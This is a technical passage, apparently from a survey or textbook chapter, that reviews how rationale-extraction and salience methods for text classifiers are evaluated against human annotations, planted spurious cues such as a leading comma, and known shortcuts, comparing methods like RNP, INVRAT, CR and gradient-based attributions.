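High precision is easy to achieve by selecting very few tokens. Selecting only a full stop from among the 18 marked tokens gives a precision of 1, but a recall of 0.06 and an F1 of 0.11. F1 penalises a short selection even when every token in it is correct. If annotators had marked all 10 of the selected tokens, precision would be 1, recall would be 10/18 = 0.56, and F1 would be 0.71, the highest possible for a selection of 10 tokens. The maximum F1 is 1 for a selection of 18 tokens and 0.67 for one of 36.

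The limit on how much text a method can select has a large effect on published scores. When Liu and colleagues let RNP select about 20 per cent of each appearance review instead of 10 per cent, its F1 rose from 48.8 to 72.1 because it selected twice as much text at nearly the same precision (69.8 per cent, compared with 69.3). F1 scores are therefore comparable only between methods that select the same share of the text.

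The score expected from random selection is a lower reference point, but papers seldom report it. If annotators marked 18 of the 126 tokens in a review, ten tokens picked at random would include 1.4 of the marked ones on average, for an F1 of about 0.10.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong sentences

Chang and colleagues showed that an extractor can score close to that reference point while its predictor stays accurate. They trained on the kind of reviews that Lei and colleagues had tried to avoid.

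Lei and colleagues built their less correlated subsets by using linear regression to predict one aspect's score from the other four. They kept the reviews with the largest errors, and stopped adding reviews when the correlation within the subset began to climb steeply. Chang and colleagues ran a similar regression, without the overall score, and trained on reviews from the half with the smallest errors, where the other aspects' scores closely predict the target aspect's score. They used 10,000 reviews per aspect, and the extractor had to select one unbroken run of 10, 20 or 30 tokens.

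They compared RNP with 3PLAYER, the three-network version of RNP from the previous section, and with their own method, INVRAT. INVRAT favours text that predicts the label in the same way across groups of reviews with different correlations. The table shows accuracy and F1, as percentages, for runs of 20 tokens.

| Method | Appearance: accuracy | Appearance: F1 | Aroma: accuracy | Aroma: F1 | Palate: accuracy | Palate: F1 |
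|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 77.7 | 12.3 | 78.9 | 34.3 | 77.1 | 21.6 |
| 3PLAYER | 82.6 | 14.5 | 83.0 | 35.8 | 79.8 | 22.6 |
| INVRAT | 81.3 | 53.5 | 81.9 | 42.6 | 80.5 | 48.0 |

A developer choosing by accuracy would pick 3PLAYER for appearance, but 84 per cent of the text it highlighted would lie outside the sentences about appearance. The accuracy figures come from validation reviews whose aspect scores are less correlated than those in the training data. This should have lowered the accuracy of a predictor that relied on the wrong aspect, but the drop was too small to reveal the problem.

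RNP did no better than chance at finding the description of the beer's appearance, with a precision of 13.5 per cent. The precision and recall figures imply that about 24 tokens per review were about appearance, and the annotated reviews average roughly 126 tokens, so words chosen at random would have a precision of around 19 per cent. The comparison is approximate because an unbroken run of words placed at random covers the opening of a review, where appearance is usually described, less often than the middle.

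There was no reason to expect 3PLAYER's extra network to help, because it penalises the extractor for leaving predictive text unselected, and in these reviews a sentence about aroma also predicts the appearance score.

INVRAT's advantage varies with the aspect and the length of the extracted text. With runs of 10 tokens, its F1 for aroma was 32.4 and 3PLAYER's was 32.6. With runs of 30 tokens, its F1 for aroma was 53.8 and RNP's was 48.0, a much smaller gap than for appearance.

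ERASER reports a similar result outside beer reviews. On FEVER, DeYoung and colleagues trained one version of RNP with human rationales and one without. The two versions scored 0.719 and 0.718 on label prediction, but their rationales had token-level F1 scores of 0.234 and 0.000, respectively.

Chang and colleagues also showed Mechanical Turk workers reviews with everything but the selected words blocked out, and asked them to guess which aspect the words were about. The researchers had held back 400 reviews per aspect for this test. Workers guessed correctly most often with INVRAT's rationales, at all three lengths.

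The test used different reviews and different judges, and its results support the annotation scores. The judges may not have been very reliable, since earlier Mechanical Turk workers had labelled beer sentences poorly, but their mistakes should affect all three methods alike. A more serious limitation is that people can recognise a topic from text that tells them nothing about the score. From the words "as for the aroma", a judge would guess the topic correctly without learning whether the beer smelled good.

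### Why RNP's scores differ so much between papers

Three experiments tested RNP on the appearance aspect but differed in almost every other way. Chang and colleagues reported an F1 of 8.1 with 10 tokens selected. *Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reported 20.0, and Liu and colleagues reported 48.8.

| | Chang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
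|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 8.1 | 20.0 | 48.8 |
| Training reviews | 10,000, strongly correlated | About 16,000 short reviews, less correlated | About 34,000, less correlated |
| Selection rule | One run of 10 tokens | Top 10% of tokens, with no penalty for fragmentation | About 10% of tokens, with a penalty for fragmentation |
| Network | GRU | BERT | GRU |
| Annotated reviews | About 1,000 | 200 | 936 |

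The choice of training reviews probably accounts for most of the gap between 8.1 and 48.8, since both experiments used a GRU and selected a similar amount of text. The lower score measures how well RNP finds the right aspect when a strong surface cue is available, and the higher score measures this after researchers have weakened the cue. A good score on the less correlated reviews is therefore not evidence that an extractor resists surface cues.

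RNP's original implementation may have done better than any of these. Lei and colleagues reported 96 per cent for appearance, but that was precision alone, with 14 per cent of the text selected. If 18.5 per cent of the text was about appearance, as in the annotated reviews that Liu and colleagues used, the F1 would be about 83. Lei and colleagues trained on more reviews, predicted exact scores instead of two classes, and used a different type of network.

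Selection rules also affect F1. When Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for fragmentation and kept BERT and the same reviews, F1 for appearance rose from 20.0 to 25.2 for RNP and from 28.0 to 39.0 for their own method, CR. CR's 11-point gain is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six methods in the original comparison. RNP may also have selected less text than the other methods in that comparison. Its recall was about a quarter of its precision, while most of the others had recall around half their precision.

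Tuning the learning rate can change which method scores higher. Zhang and colleagues first trained FR, the method with a shared encoder, at a relatively high learning rate. Its F1 for palate was 22.4, below CR's 26.5. When they later cut the learning rate to one fifth, FR's F1 rose to 31.8. On aroma, the same change raised FR's F1 from 28.0 to 35.4 but lowered its accuracy from 86.0 to 81.7 per cent, so choosing the learning rate by accuracy would have selected the model with the worse rationales.

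Liu and colleagues ran FR themselves, following Zhang and colleagues' setup with BERT, and it scored 30.9 on palate, 8.5 points above the score Zhang and colleagues had first published. Adding A2I, which trains against an attacker, raised FR's score by a further 2.4 points. The difference between the two laboratories' results for the same baseline was therefore more than three times the improvement being tested. Liu and colleagues rightly compared A2I with their own run of FR, but they copied the other baselines' scores in that table from Zhang and colleagues.

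Random variation makes small differences even harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found that RNP's scores had a standard deviation of 4.9 points on palate and 4.3 on aroma across five seeds. The spread may be smaller with a GRU, but Liu and colleagues used only one seed, so their experiments can't show whether it is.

INVRAT's results show how much a finding can depend on these choices. With 10 tokens selected, Chang and colleagues found that it beat RNP by 21 points on appearance, 12 on aroma and 3 on palate. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the gaps were 7, 1 and 1. They used reviews whose aspect scores were less correlated, which left INVRAT less correlation to correct for. In the public version of those reviews, each review also has a score for only one aspect, so Zhang and colleagues had to estimate the missing scores before they could group the reviews for INVRAT.

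### When annotations can stand in for causes

Human annotations are a good substitute for causal evidence when they mark text about what the label rates. In beer reviews, for example, the sentences that experts labelled "look" are the ones that should change the appearance score a reader infers. Annotators also understand what the sentences mean, so unlike MMI they can pick out the one about smell from three that are equally predictive.

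This is the best argument for annotation scores, and it is strong for beer reviews. Lei and colleagues chose these reviews because they leave little ambiguity about what counts as a rationale, and the kappa of 0.93 between experts supports that choice. An extractor can't raise its score by exploiting a correlated aspect, because the text about that aspect lies in other sentences. Small faults in the annotations also cannot explain very low precision, such as when 86 per cent of the words RNP selects for appearance are about something else.

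High scores are less conclusive, because the annotations label whole sentences by topic, and only some of the words in a sentence are evidence. One review in Chang and colleagues' paper begins "into a pint glass, poured a solid black" and then describes the head and the lacing. The annotations count "into", "a" and the comma as much as "solid black", so an extractor could choose mostly uninformative words from the right sentence and still have high precision. The annotations can also exclude real evidence. If a reviewer ended with "a gorgeous beer in every way", an annotator would probably label the sentence "overall", even though it is also evidence about appearance.

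Incomplete marking is a bigger problem in other datasets. DeYoung and colleagues note that most rationales in ERASER are sufficient to justify the label but don't necessarily include all the evidence. A long film review may praise the acting in one paragraph and the script in another, and either could be enough to show that the review is positive. If the annotator marked only the paragraph about the acting, an extractor that selected only the paragraph about the script would have a precision and recall of zero. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected complete annotations for the test reviews in Movie Reviews and for part of the test data in BoolQ and Evidence Inference. With complete annotations, the extractor would no longer lose precision for choosing the script paragraph, but its recall would still be low even though that paragraph is enough to justify the label.

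Annotation rules can also exclude causes of the label. When the second sentence neither followed from the first nor contradicted it, e-SNLI annotators could mark words only in the second sentence. For the pair "A man plays the guitar" and "A man plays the guitar for his wife", an annotator would mark "for his wife", but the label depends just as much on the first sentence not mentioning a wife. If the first sentence also said he was playing for his wife, the correct label would change.

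Gaps like these lower every method's score, so comparing extracts of equal length may still rank the methods correctly. But people tend to mark whole phrases, which favours methods that select unbroken text over those that select a few decisive words. Zhang and colleagues' gains from penalising fragmentation may partly reflect this preference.

None of these defences applies to faithfulness. A salience method that correctly exposed an appearance classifier's reliance on aroma comments would score close to zero. Human marks are an imperfect guide even for a well-trained model. Bao and colleagues compared them with the attention weights of hotel classifiers trained on large amounts of labelled data, and found an average distance between 0.52 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 (the same pattern) to 1 (no overlap). This is partly because people mark a whole phrase equally, while a model can give "clean"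 more weight than "and so was".

On Movie Reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared attention weights with LIME, a salience method that fits a simple model to a classifier's outputs on altered copies of a text. Attention agreed better with human annotations, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.42, against 0.28 for LIME and 0.26 for random scores. But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest reduced the classifier's confidence more than deleting those with the most attention.

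## Planting a false cue in the training data

The result of comparing rationales with human annotations depends on what the annotators counted as evidence. Planting a false cue avoids this problem. Researchers insert a meaningless marker, such as a comma at the start of a review, into the training texts so that it correlates with the label, then check whether the extractor selects it. The comma is not causal evidence because it gives no reason to call a film good.

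The procedure has five steps.

1. Choose a marker that has no bearing on the label, such as one extra punctuation mark at the start of each review.
2. Set the cue strength α, the probability that the marker agrees with the label. With α = 0.8, 80 per cent of positive reviews start with an extra comma and 20 per cent with an extra full stop. For negative reviews the proportions are the other way round.
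3. Train the extractor and the predictor on the marked reviews as usual.
4. Calculate the marker selection rate, which is the share of marked reviews whose rationale includes the marker.
5. Measure accuracy on new reviews in which the tie between marker and label is weaker, reversed or absent.

It helps to repeat the training with α = 0.5, so that every review has a marker but the marker gives no information about the label. Liu and colleagues found that an extractor and a predictor can use even uninformative punctuation as a code. If the extractor still selects the marker in this run, the planted correlation can't be the reason.

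The selection rate also needs a baseline. An extractor that picked 10 per cent of the words at random would include the marker in about 10 per cent of reviews.

### What the marker is worth

A classifier that uses only the marker learns that a comma means "positive" and a full stop means "negative", so it is right whenever the marker agrees with the label. With α = 0.8, its accuracy is 80 per cent. If the test reviews reverse this correlation, so that the marker agrees with the label in only 20 per cent of them, its accuracy falls to 20 per cent. If the marker is absent, the classifier can only guess.

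MMI favours selecting the marker even when the real evidence is a better predictor. Suppose the evidence in a review indicates the correct label 87 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.56 bits of uncertainty. Adding a marker with α = 0.8, whose errors are independent of those in the evidence, lowers the uncertainty to 0.43 bits. Accuracy stays at 87 per cent because the predictor should still follow the evidence when the two disagree, but it can be more confident when they agree, so the training loss falls. An extractor with room for one more word should therefore select the marker. If it doesn't, either it has failed to learn the cue or something other than MMI is preventing the selection.

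### A comma in film reviews

Chang and colleagues ran this control on IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews with positive or negative labels. They split the 25,000 training reviews into two environments and added a comma or full stop to the start of each review. The intended rule gives a positive review a comma and a negative review a full stop with probability α, and the opposite mark otherwise. A misprint in the preprint's formula makes a comma equally likely for both labels, which would leave no false cue for the extractor to learn.

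The cue strength was 0.9 and 0.7 in the two training environments, 0.5 in the validation reviews, and 0.1 and 0.3 in the two parts of the test set. If the two training environments are the same size, and so are the two parts of the test set, a classifier that used only the marker would be right 80 per cent of the time in training, 50 per cent in validation and 20 per cent in testing.

| Method | Marker selected (%) | Validation accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
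|---|---|---|---|
| Marker only (calculated) | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Classifier with the full text | 100 | 82.90 | 78.00 |
| RNP | 78.24 | 78.90 | 72.25 |
| INVRAT | 0.00 | 86.65 | 87.05 |

RNP selected the marker in more than three quarters of the test reviews, and INVRAT never selected it. INVRAT was also about 15 points more accurate than RNP on the test set, and more accurate than the classifier that had the full text.

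RNP can't have relied on the marker alone, though, or its test accuracy would have been near 20 per cent. The validation and test reviews are random halves of the same collection, so they should be about equally difficult. The main difference is that the marker is right in 50 per cent of the validation reviews and 20 per cent of the test reviews. If a model's prediction follows the marker in a share p of reviews, its accuracy should fall by 0.3 × p from validation to test. RNP's accuracy fell by 6.65 points, so its p is about 22 per cent. The full-text classifier's fell by 4.9 points, so its p is about 16 per cent.

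These estimates are rough, but they show that a model can select a marker without depending on it. RNP highlighted the marker in 78 per cent of reviews, but the marker seems to have decided the prediction in fewer than a third of those. The selection rate is the right measure of whether a method finds causal evidence, since any highlighted comma is a mistake, but the fall in accuracy is more informative about what the model relies on.

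Chang and colleagues chose training settings, such as the number of passes through the data, by accuracy on the validation reviews, where the marker was useless. This favours settings that ignore the marker, and a developer facing an unknown cue would have no such validation set, so INVRAT's success is slightly less convincing. RNP's failure is more convincing, because it selected the marker even though its settings were chosen the same way.

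### The same marker in beer reviews

Zhang and colleagues planted the marker in short beer reviews with a single cue strength of 0.8. They put it in the first sentence, which is usually about appearance, so they tested only aroma and palate. They trained six methods with BERT, using five random seeds, and highlighted the top 10 per cent of the words in each review.

Two of the six methods are new here. VIB uses an information-bottleneck penalty to keep rationales short. A2R, from *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, trains a second predictor on the whole text, weighted by the extractor's selection probabilities, and pushes the two predictors to agree.

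The table shows the marker selection rate and the F1 of the rationales against human annotations. For comparison, it also gives each method's F1 after training on the same reviews without markers.

| Method | Aroma: marker selected (%) | Aroma: F1 | Aroma: F1, no marker | Palate: marker selected (%) | Palate: F1 | Palate: F1, no marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIB | 97.6 | 20.1 | 30.1 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 23.6 |
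| RNP | 97.4 | 18.4 | 27.6 | 55.7 | 18.6 | 22.8 |
| A2R | 60.7 | 26.8 | 29.8 | 39.7 | 22.0 | 25.4 |
| FR | 41.2 | 27.0 | 28.0 | 11.6 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| INVRAT | 40.3 | 27.9 | 28.3 | 7.2 | 22.5 | 23.8 |
| CR | 37.9 | 37.8 | 39.0 | 3.0 | 23.8 | 26.5 |

Zhang and colleagues call the selection rate a "false discovery rate", but in statistics that term normally means the share of selected items that are wrong. These reviews average about 90 words, so a rationale has about nine. If a method selected the planted comma and eight words of good evidence in every review, its false discovery rate would be about 11 per cent in the usual sense but 100 per cent on Zhang and colleagues' measure.

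They measured the selection rate on validation reviews, which had markers, and F1 on 200 annotated test reviews, which did not. A low F1 therefore means that an extractor trained with the comma had learned less about where the real evidence is, not that it highlighted the comma. RNP's F1 for aroma was 9 points lower than when it was trained without markers, and VIB's was 10 points lower.

CR, Zhang and colleagues' own method, had the lowest selection rate on both aspects. Its training includes a causal term that favours words whose removal would make the predicted label less likely. The comparison with VIB, which has the same sparsity penalty but no causal term, is the best evidence that this term helps. Adding it cut the selection rate from 97.6 to 37.9 per cent on aroma and from 23.2 to 3.0 per cent on palate.

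The comparison with the other methods is less favourable to CR. On aroma, CR's selection rate is only 2.4 points below INVRAT's, which had a standard deviation of 3.1 points. CR's rate is also still almost four times what random selection would give. FR's rate is close to CR's, although FR's shared encoder was designed to prevent degeneration, not to filter out cues in the data. A low selection rate therefore doesn't show that a method has identified causes.

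CR's F1 doesn't show that it resists the planted comma either. CR led INVRAT on aroma by almost 11 points before the comma was added and by about 10 points afterwards, so its lead came from something else.

CR's lead over FR in F1 depends on training settings. When Zhang and colleagues halved FR's training time on the marked reviews, its F1 rose to 39.0 on aroma and 32.6 on palate, above CR on both. FR's accuracy fell from 84.5 to 78.0 per cent on aroma but did not change on palate. Zhang and colleagues did not report how often this version of FR selected the marker.

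### Why INVRAT's zero did not carry over

INVRAT selected the marker in none of the film reviews but in 40 per cent of the beer reviews labelled for aroma. The environments are the most likely explanation for this difference. INVRAT penalises text that predicts the label differently in different environments, so it can reject a cue only if the cue's strength varies between them.

In the film reviews, the marker's strength was 0.9 in one environment and 0.7 in the other. A predictor given only the marker has to rely on the average strength of 0.8, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the label. A predictor that is also given the environment can weight the marker more heavily where it is stronger, which lowers the average uncertainty to 0.68 bits. INVRAT uses this small difference to identify the marker as unreliable.

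The comma's strength was 0.8 throughout the beer reviews. Zhang and colleagues formed INVRAT's environments from estimated aspect scores, which have no planned connection with the comma. Knowing the environment would then make the comma no more informative, so the gap would be close to zero. By INVRAT's criterion, the comma would be as stable as real evidence, so there would be no basis for rejecting it.

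The two results are compatible because the experiments differed in how the data was divided. In the film reviews, Chang and colleagues gave INVRAT a division of the data that exposed the cue, although they didn't specify which words to avoid. Zhang and colleagues tested what happens without such a division. Their test is closer to ordinary practice, where a developer who doesn't know the cue can't be sure of dividing the data in a way that exposes it.

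INVRAT still selected the marker much less often than RNP did, so the environments don't explain everything. The experiments also used different models, a GRU for Chang and colleagues and BERT for Zhang and colleagues. The beer validation reviews also kept the marker at full strength, so choosing settings by validation accuracy would have favored models that relied on it.

### Cue strength and position

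A small change in cue strength can reverse the conclusion about a method. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* tested three cue strengths on beer reviews, using a GRU extractor that had to select one whole sentence. The marker was in the first sentence, which contained the annotated evidence in at most 0.5 per cent of test reviews. The table shows how often each method selected the first sentence.

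| Cue strength | Aroma: RNP (%) | Aroma: A2R (%) | Palate: RNP (%) | Palate: A2R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 12.6 | 12.2 | 24.3 | 18.8 |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 20.9 | 100.0 | 22.0 |
| 0.80 | 99.9 | 29.8 | 100.0 | 29.6 |

At a cue strength of 0.7, RNP and A2R look equally good on aroma, but at 0.8, RNP selects the wrong sentence almost every time. Testing at only one strength can therefore make a fragile method look safe, so testing at a range of strengths is much more informative.

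At all three strengths, the cue was less accurate than the real evidence allows, so RNP didn't choose it simply because it was more predictive. The paper attributes the choice to interlocking, a trap that can arise when the extractor and predictor are trained together. In its example, the two networks can settle on a good sentence or a bad one. The loss is 1 if both settle on the good sentence and 2 if both settle on the bad one. But if the predictor has adapted to the bad sentence and the extractor switches to the good one, the loss jumps to 10. Neither network can lower the loss by changing alone, so they stay with the bad sentence.

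An easily learned marker can lead the networks into this trap before they have learned to use the real evidence. The test therefore measures both how quickly the networks learn each kind of text and how well that text predicts the label. If the real evidence is easy to learn, as plain praise in a film review might be, a method can pass without any special resistance to cues, and it might still fail on a task with subtler evidence.

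If the cue is stronger than the real evidence and the rationale has room for only one sentence, MMI scores the sentence with the cue higher. A failure then doesn't show whether the training or the criterion is at fault.

Position can also mislead. The test reviews in the table had no markers, but RNP still selected the first sentence. It had apparently learned to choose a position rather than look for a comma. When the researchers added markers to the test reviews, RNP again chose the first sentence in every palate review at the two higher strengths.

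The same paper produced this failure without a planted cue. The researchers first trained the predictor on opening sentences alone for 20 passes through the data, then trained both networks together. RNP selected the first sentence in 80.5 per cent of aroma reviews and in all palate reviews. A2R selected it in 41.5 per cent of aroma reviews and 97.0 per cent of palate reviews. If a planted marker always sits in the same place, we can't tell whether a method is selecting the marker or the position. Placing the marker in a random sentence of each review would let us distinguish the two.

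These results are also a reason not to call one aspect harder than another. RNP was more easily misled on palate here, but in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which used BERT and single words instead of sentences, it selected the marker far more often on aroma.

### Checking that the test is fair

A selection rate of zero is little evidence that a method avoids false cues if the cue was too weak or obscure for any network to learn. The simplest check is to train an ordinary classifier on the same marked texts, then test it on texts where the link between cue and label is reversed. If its accuracy doesn't fall, the planting has failed. In the film reviews, the full-text classifier lost 4.9 points of accuracy and RNP selected the marker most of the time, so the cue was learnable.

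For beer, the evidence is strong on aroma, where RNP and VIB selected the marker almost every time. It is weaker on palate, where VIB selected the marker in only 23.2 per cent of reviews, even without a causal term. CR's 3.0 per cent is still a clear improvement.

Some methods are bound to fail this test by design. In 3PLAYER, from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, any planted comma that the extractor leaves out gives the third network an easy clue, which increases the extractor's penalty. Chang and colleagues excluded 3PLAYER from the film experiment, reasoning that it would obviously select all the planted punctuation.

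They were probably right, but the outcome depends on the margin by which the predictor must outperform the third network before 3PLAYER's penalty stops applying. Suppose the predictor is right 87 per cent of the time from real evidence, and the third network is right 80 per cent of the time from the leftover comma. Because the gap is 7 points, this part of the training gives the extractor a reason to pick up the comma if the margin is 10 points, but not if it is 5. In either case, selecting the comma would show that 3PLAYER collects predictive text as intended, not that its training had gone wrong.

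A method can also pass this test because of how it is built. An extractor with a rule against selecting punctuation would have a marker selection rate of zero, but it might still select the wrong sentence in every review.

### From a comma to natural cues

Failing this test is strong evidence against an extractor. If it selects a comma in 97 per cent of reviews, there is no reason to trust it to reject a cue that looks like real evidence. Passing is much weaker evidence in its favour, because a comma is unlike most natural cues. It is a single meaningless token in a fixed place, and the extractor can drop it without losing real evidence. A natural cue such as praise for a beer's aroma is spread over several words, resembles praise for its palate, and may share a sentence with it.

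INVRAT had a perfect record with the comma, but it clearly did less well on the strongly correlated beer reviews that Chang and colleagues used. Its 20-word rationales for those reviews had a precision of 58 per cent for appearance, 43 for aroma and 44 for palate, so between 42 and 57 per cent of the highlighted words were outside the sentences about the right aspect. Not all of those words were surface cues.

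Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, argue that planted letters, words and punctuation are unrealistically simple. They built subtler cues and tested A2R, CR and an ordinary BERT classifier on them. For one cue, they joined each palate review to an aroma review with the same rating, so that praise for the aroma went with praise for the palate. They then tested the models on pairs whose ratings always disagreed.

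CR's accuracy fell from 78.6 to 68.2 per cent when the ratings disagreed, and A2R's fell from 78.9 to 62.0. BERT's fell the most, from 91.2 to 69.5, but remained slightly higher than CR's. CR's accuracy dropped less than BERT's because it started lower, not because CR performed better once the cue became misleading.

This test is severe because the aroma and palate ratings matched in every training example, so the labels alone gave no reason to prefer the text about palate. When Zhou and colleagues matched the ratings with a probability of 0.8 instead, the gap between CR's accuracy on matching pairs and on conflicting pairs shrank from 10 points to 3. With a probability of 0.6, it was half a point. CR seems to handle a moderate correlation of this kind, at least when the text about each aspect comes from a separate review.

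Whether an extractor can avoid a cue also depends on whether the cue has a sentence to itself. Zhou and colleagues added an opening sentence to Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, saying where the reviewer was writing from. Country names went with high ratings and city names with low ones. When the researchers reversed this pattern, A2R, which selects whole sentences, lost only 0.4 points of accuracy, perhaps because it could leave the added sentence out of its rationale.

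In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the reviews so that formal language went with high ratings and casual language with low ones. When they reversed this pairing, A2R's accuracy fell from 51.0 to 21.2 per cent, a larger drop than BERT's. Every sentence carried the style, so no choice of sentences could exclude it. They measured only how well the methods predicted ratings, not which words the methods selected. A selection rate would be of little use here anyway, because even a rationale made up entirely of real evidence would contain the cue.

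## Testing whether highlighting methods reveal a known shortcut

An extractor fails the planted-cue test if it selects the comma. A salience method applied to a trained classifier should instead rank the comma first if the classifier relies on it, so that a developer can see the fault. This tests whether the method is faithful to the classifier, not whether it finds causal evidence.

Developers need to test salience methods on a known shortcut because the methods often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied four common methods to the same BERT sentiment classifier and the same sentence. One method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, another gave it a middling score, and the other two gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the model associated certain names with good reviews couldn't have confirmed or ruled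 that out from these highlights.

### Proving that the model uses the shortcut

Bastings and colleagues' protocol has six steps.

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single token that gives away the label.
2. Add synthetic examples to a real dataset. Each is a real text with the shortcut inserted and the label changed, if necessary, to match the shortcut. Build a separate test set entirely from such examples.
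3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data. They should be about equally accurate on ordinary test texts.
4. Check that the first model uses the shortcut.
5. Rank the tokens in each synthetic test text with every salience method under comparison.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the shortcut tokens.

They tried three types of shortcut, using made-up tokens that never occur in the original data:

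- Single token: #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1.
- Token in context: #0 and #1 have these meanings only if a third special token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: the text contains both #0 and #1, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The last two resemble a shortcut that researchers had already found in BERT classifiers trained on IMDB film reviews. If a review contains a rating like "3 out of 10", these classifiers largely ignore the rest of it. The "3" alone doesn't indicate a bad review, and neither do the same four tokens scattered in a different order.

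For the two-token shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues also inserted only one of the tokens into some ordinary training texts without changing the label, so that neither token alone reliably predicted the label. The synthetic examples made each training set 20 per cent larger, so they made up a sixth of the total.

Step 4 checks that the model trained with the shortcut is almost 100 per cent accurate on the synthetic test set, and that the model trained on the original data, without the shortcut, does no better than guessing. Both conditions held for BERT and for an LSTM, a smaller recurrent network similar to a GRU. Across three datasets and three shortcuts, the models trained with a shortcut scored at least 99.7 per cent, and those trained on the original data all scored 50 per cent.

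The figure is 50 per cent because the shortcut, which determines the new label, is chosen at random and so contradicts the original label about half the time. In the other half, the review's own words also support the new label, and the model might be using them as well as the shortcut. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the test with shortcuts that always contradicted the original label, and the results were very similar.

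The checks are weaker evidence for the two-token shortcuts. The third special token appears in every text of the token-in-context test set, so a model that ignored it would still score 100 per cent. A salience method that gave the token a low rank would then describe the model correctly but lose half its precision.

Models can also rely on a cue to different degrees. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measure this reliance in image classifiers with a "spurious score". They add the cue to images that lack it and that the model doesn't assign to the cue's class, then record how often the prediction switches to that class. They treat a model as reliant if the score is above 0.85, and as normal if it is below 0.1 for every cue and class they test.

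### Precision and mean rank

Bastings and colleagues score each method with two measures. If a shortcut has k tokens, then for each text

precision@k = (number of shortcut tokens among the k highest-ranked tokens) / k

The mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find every shortcut token. Its best possible value is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair. (The formula printed in the paper has a set difference the wrong way round, but the definition in words is clear.)

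Suppose two test texts each contain the ordered pair #0 and #1 as a shortcut. In the first text, the ranking begins with #1, "dull", "plot", "the" and #0. One of the top two tokens belongs to the shortcut, so the precision is 0.5. The rank is 5 because the last shortcut token is in fifth place. In the second text, the shortcut tokens take the top two places, so the precision is 1 and the rank is 2. The mean precision is 0.75 and the mean rank is 3.5. If #0 had been in 200th place in the first text, the mean precision would still be 0.75, but the mean rank would be 101.

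### Results for BERT and the LSTM

The gradient for a token is a vector of hundreds of numbers, and the gradient norm (L2) reduces it to a single number, the vector's length. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the token's representation, and the resulting scores can be negative. Integrated gradients depends on the baseline, the blank input from which its steps begin. LIME's main setting is the number of altered copies of the text it uses.

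The table shows the lowest and highest precision across the three datasets. SST2 contains short texts labelled by sentiment, IMDB contains reviews about ten times as long, and the third dataset contains Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not.

| Method | LSTM: single token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: single token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
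| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, unknown-word (LSTM) or mask (BERT) baseline | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.71–0.79 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
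| LIME, 100 copies | 0.92–0.98 | 0.50–0.80 | 0.59–0.83 | 0.67–0.91 | 0.54–0.80 | 0.44–0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Random ranking | 0.00–0.06 | 0.01–0.10 | 0.01–0.10 | – | – | – |

On BERT, the gradient norm was almost perfect. Its lowest precision was 0.87, for tokens in context in the long IMDB reviews. The mean rank there still rounds to 2, so a missed token was usually just below the top two. On the LSTM, the same method had a precision of about 0.5 for every two-token shortcut. It typically found one token and ranked the other much lower. For ordered pairs in IMDB reviews, the mean rank was 50.

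The LSTM seems to have used both tokens, though the two checks can't rule out that it used only one. Integrated gradients reached a precision of 0.95 on the same LSTM for both two-token shortcuts in the toxicity data, and a token that the model ignored would be unlikely to rank so high. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its layers have residual connections, which carry information past each layer unchanged.

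Gradient times input shows that a simple test can be misleading. On the LSTM, it found every single-token shortcut. For tokens in context in IMDB reviews, its precision fell to 0.35 and its mean rank was 212, worse than the 161 of a random ranking. This is probably because tokens that count as evidence against the prediction get negative scores and drop to the bottom of the ranking.

Small choices within a method mattered about as much as the choice of method. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the components of BERT's gradient instead of taking the gradient's length, precision on single tokens fell from 0.99 to about 0.4, because positive and negative components cancel out. They blame averaging for the 12 to 13 per cent accuracy that *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues, 2021) reported for single-token shortcuts in SST2. Averaging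 can't be the whole explanation, since Bastings and colleagues' own precision with the averaged gradient was above 0.4 on that dataset.

The precision of integrated gradients on BERT depended heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of zeros, the method scored the same as gradient times input, which needs much less computation. Using BERT's mask token instead raised precision for single tokens from 0.29 to 0.71 in SST2 and from 0.59 to 0.99 in IMDB. A padding token did even better on single tokens in SST2, at 0.79, but its precision on ordered pairs in the same dataset was 0.14. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. By contrast, LIME's precision on BERT for single tokens in the toxicity data rose from 0.67 with 100 altered copies to 0.98 with 1,000, though 3,000 copies added almost nothing.

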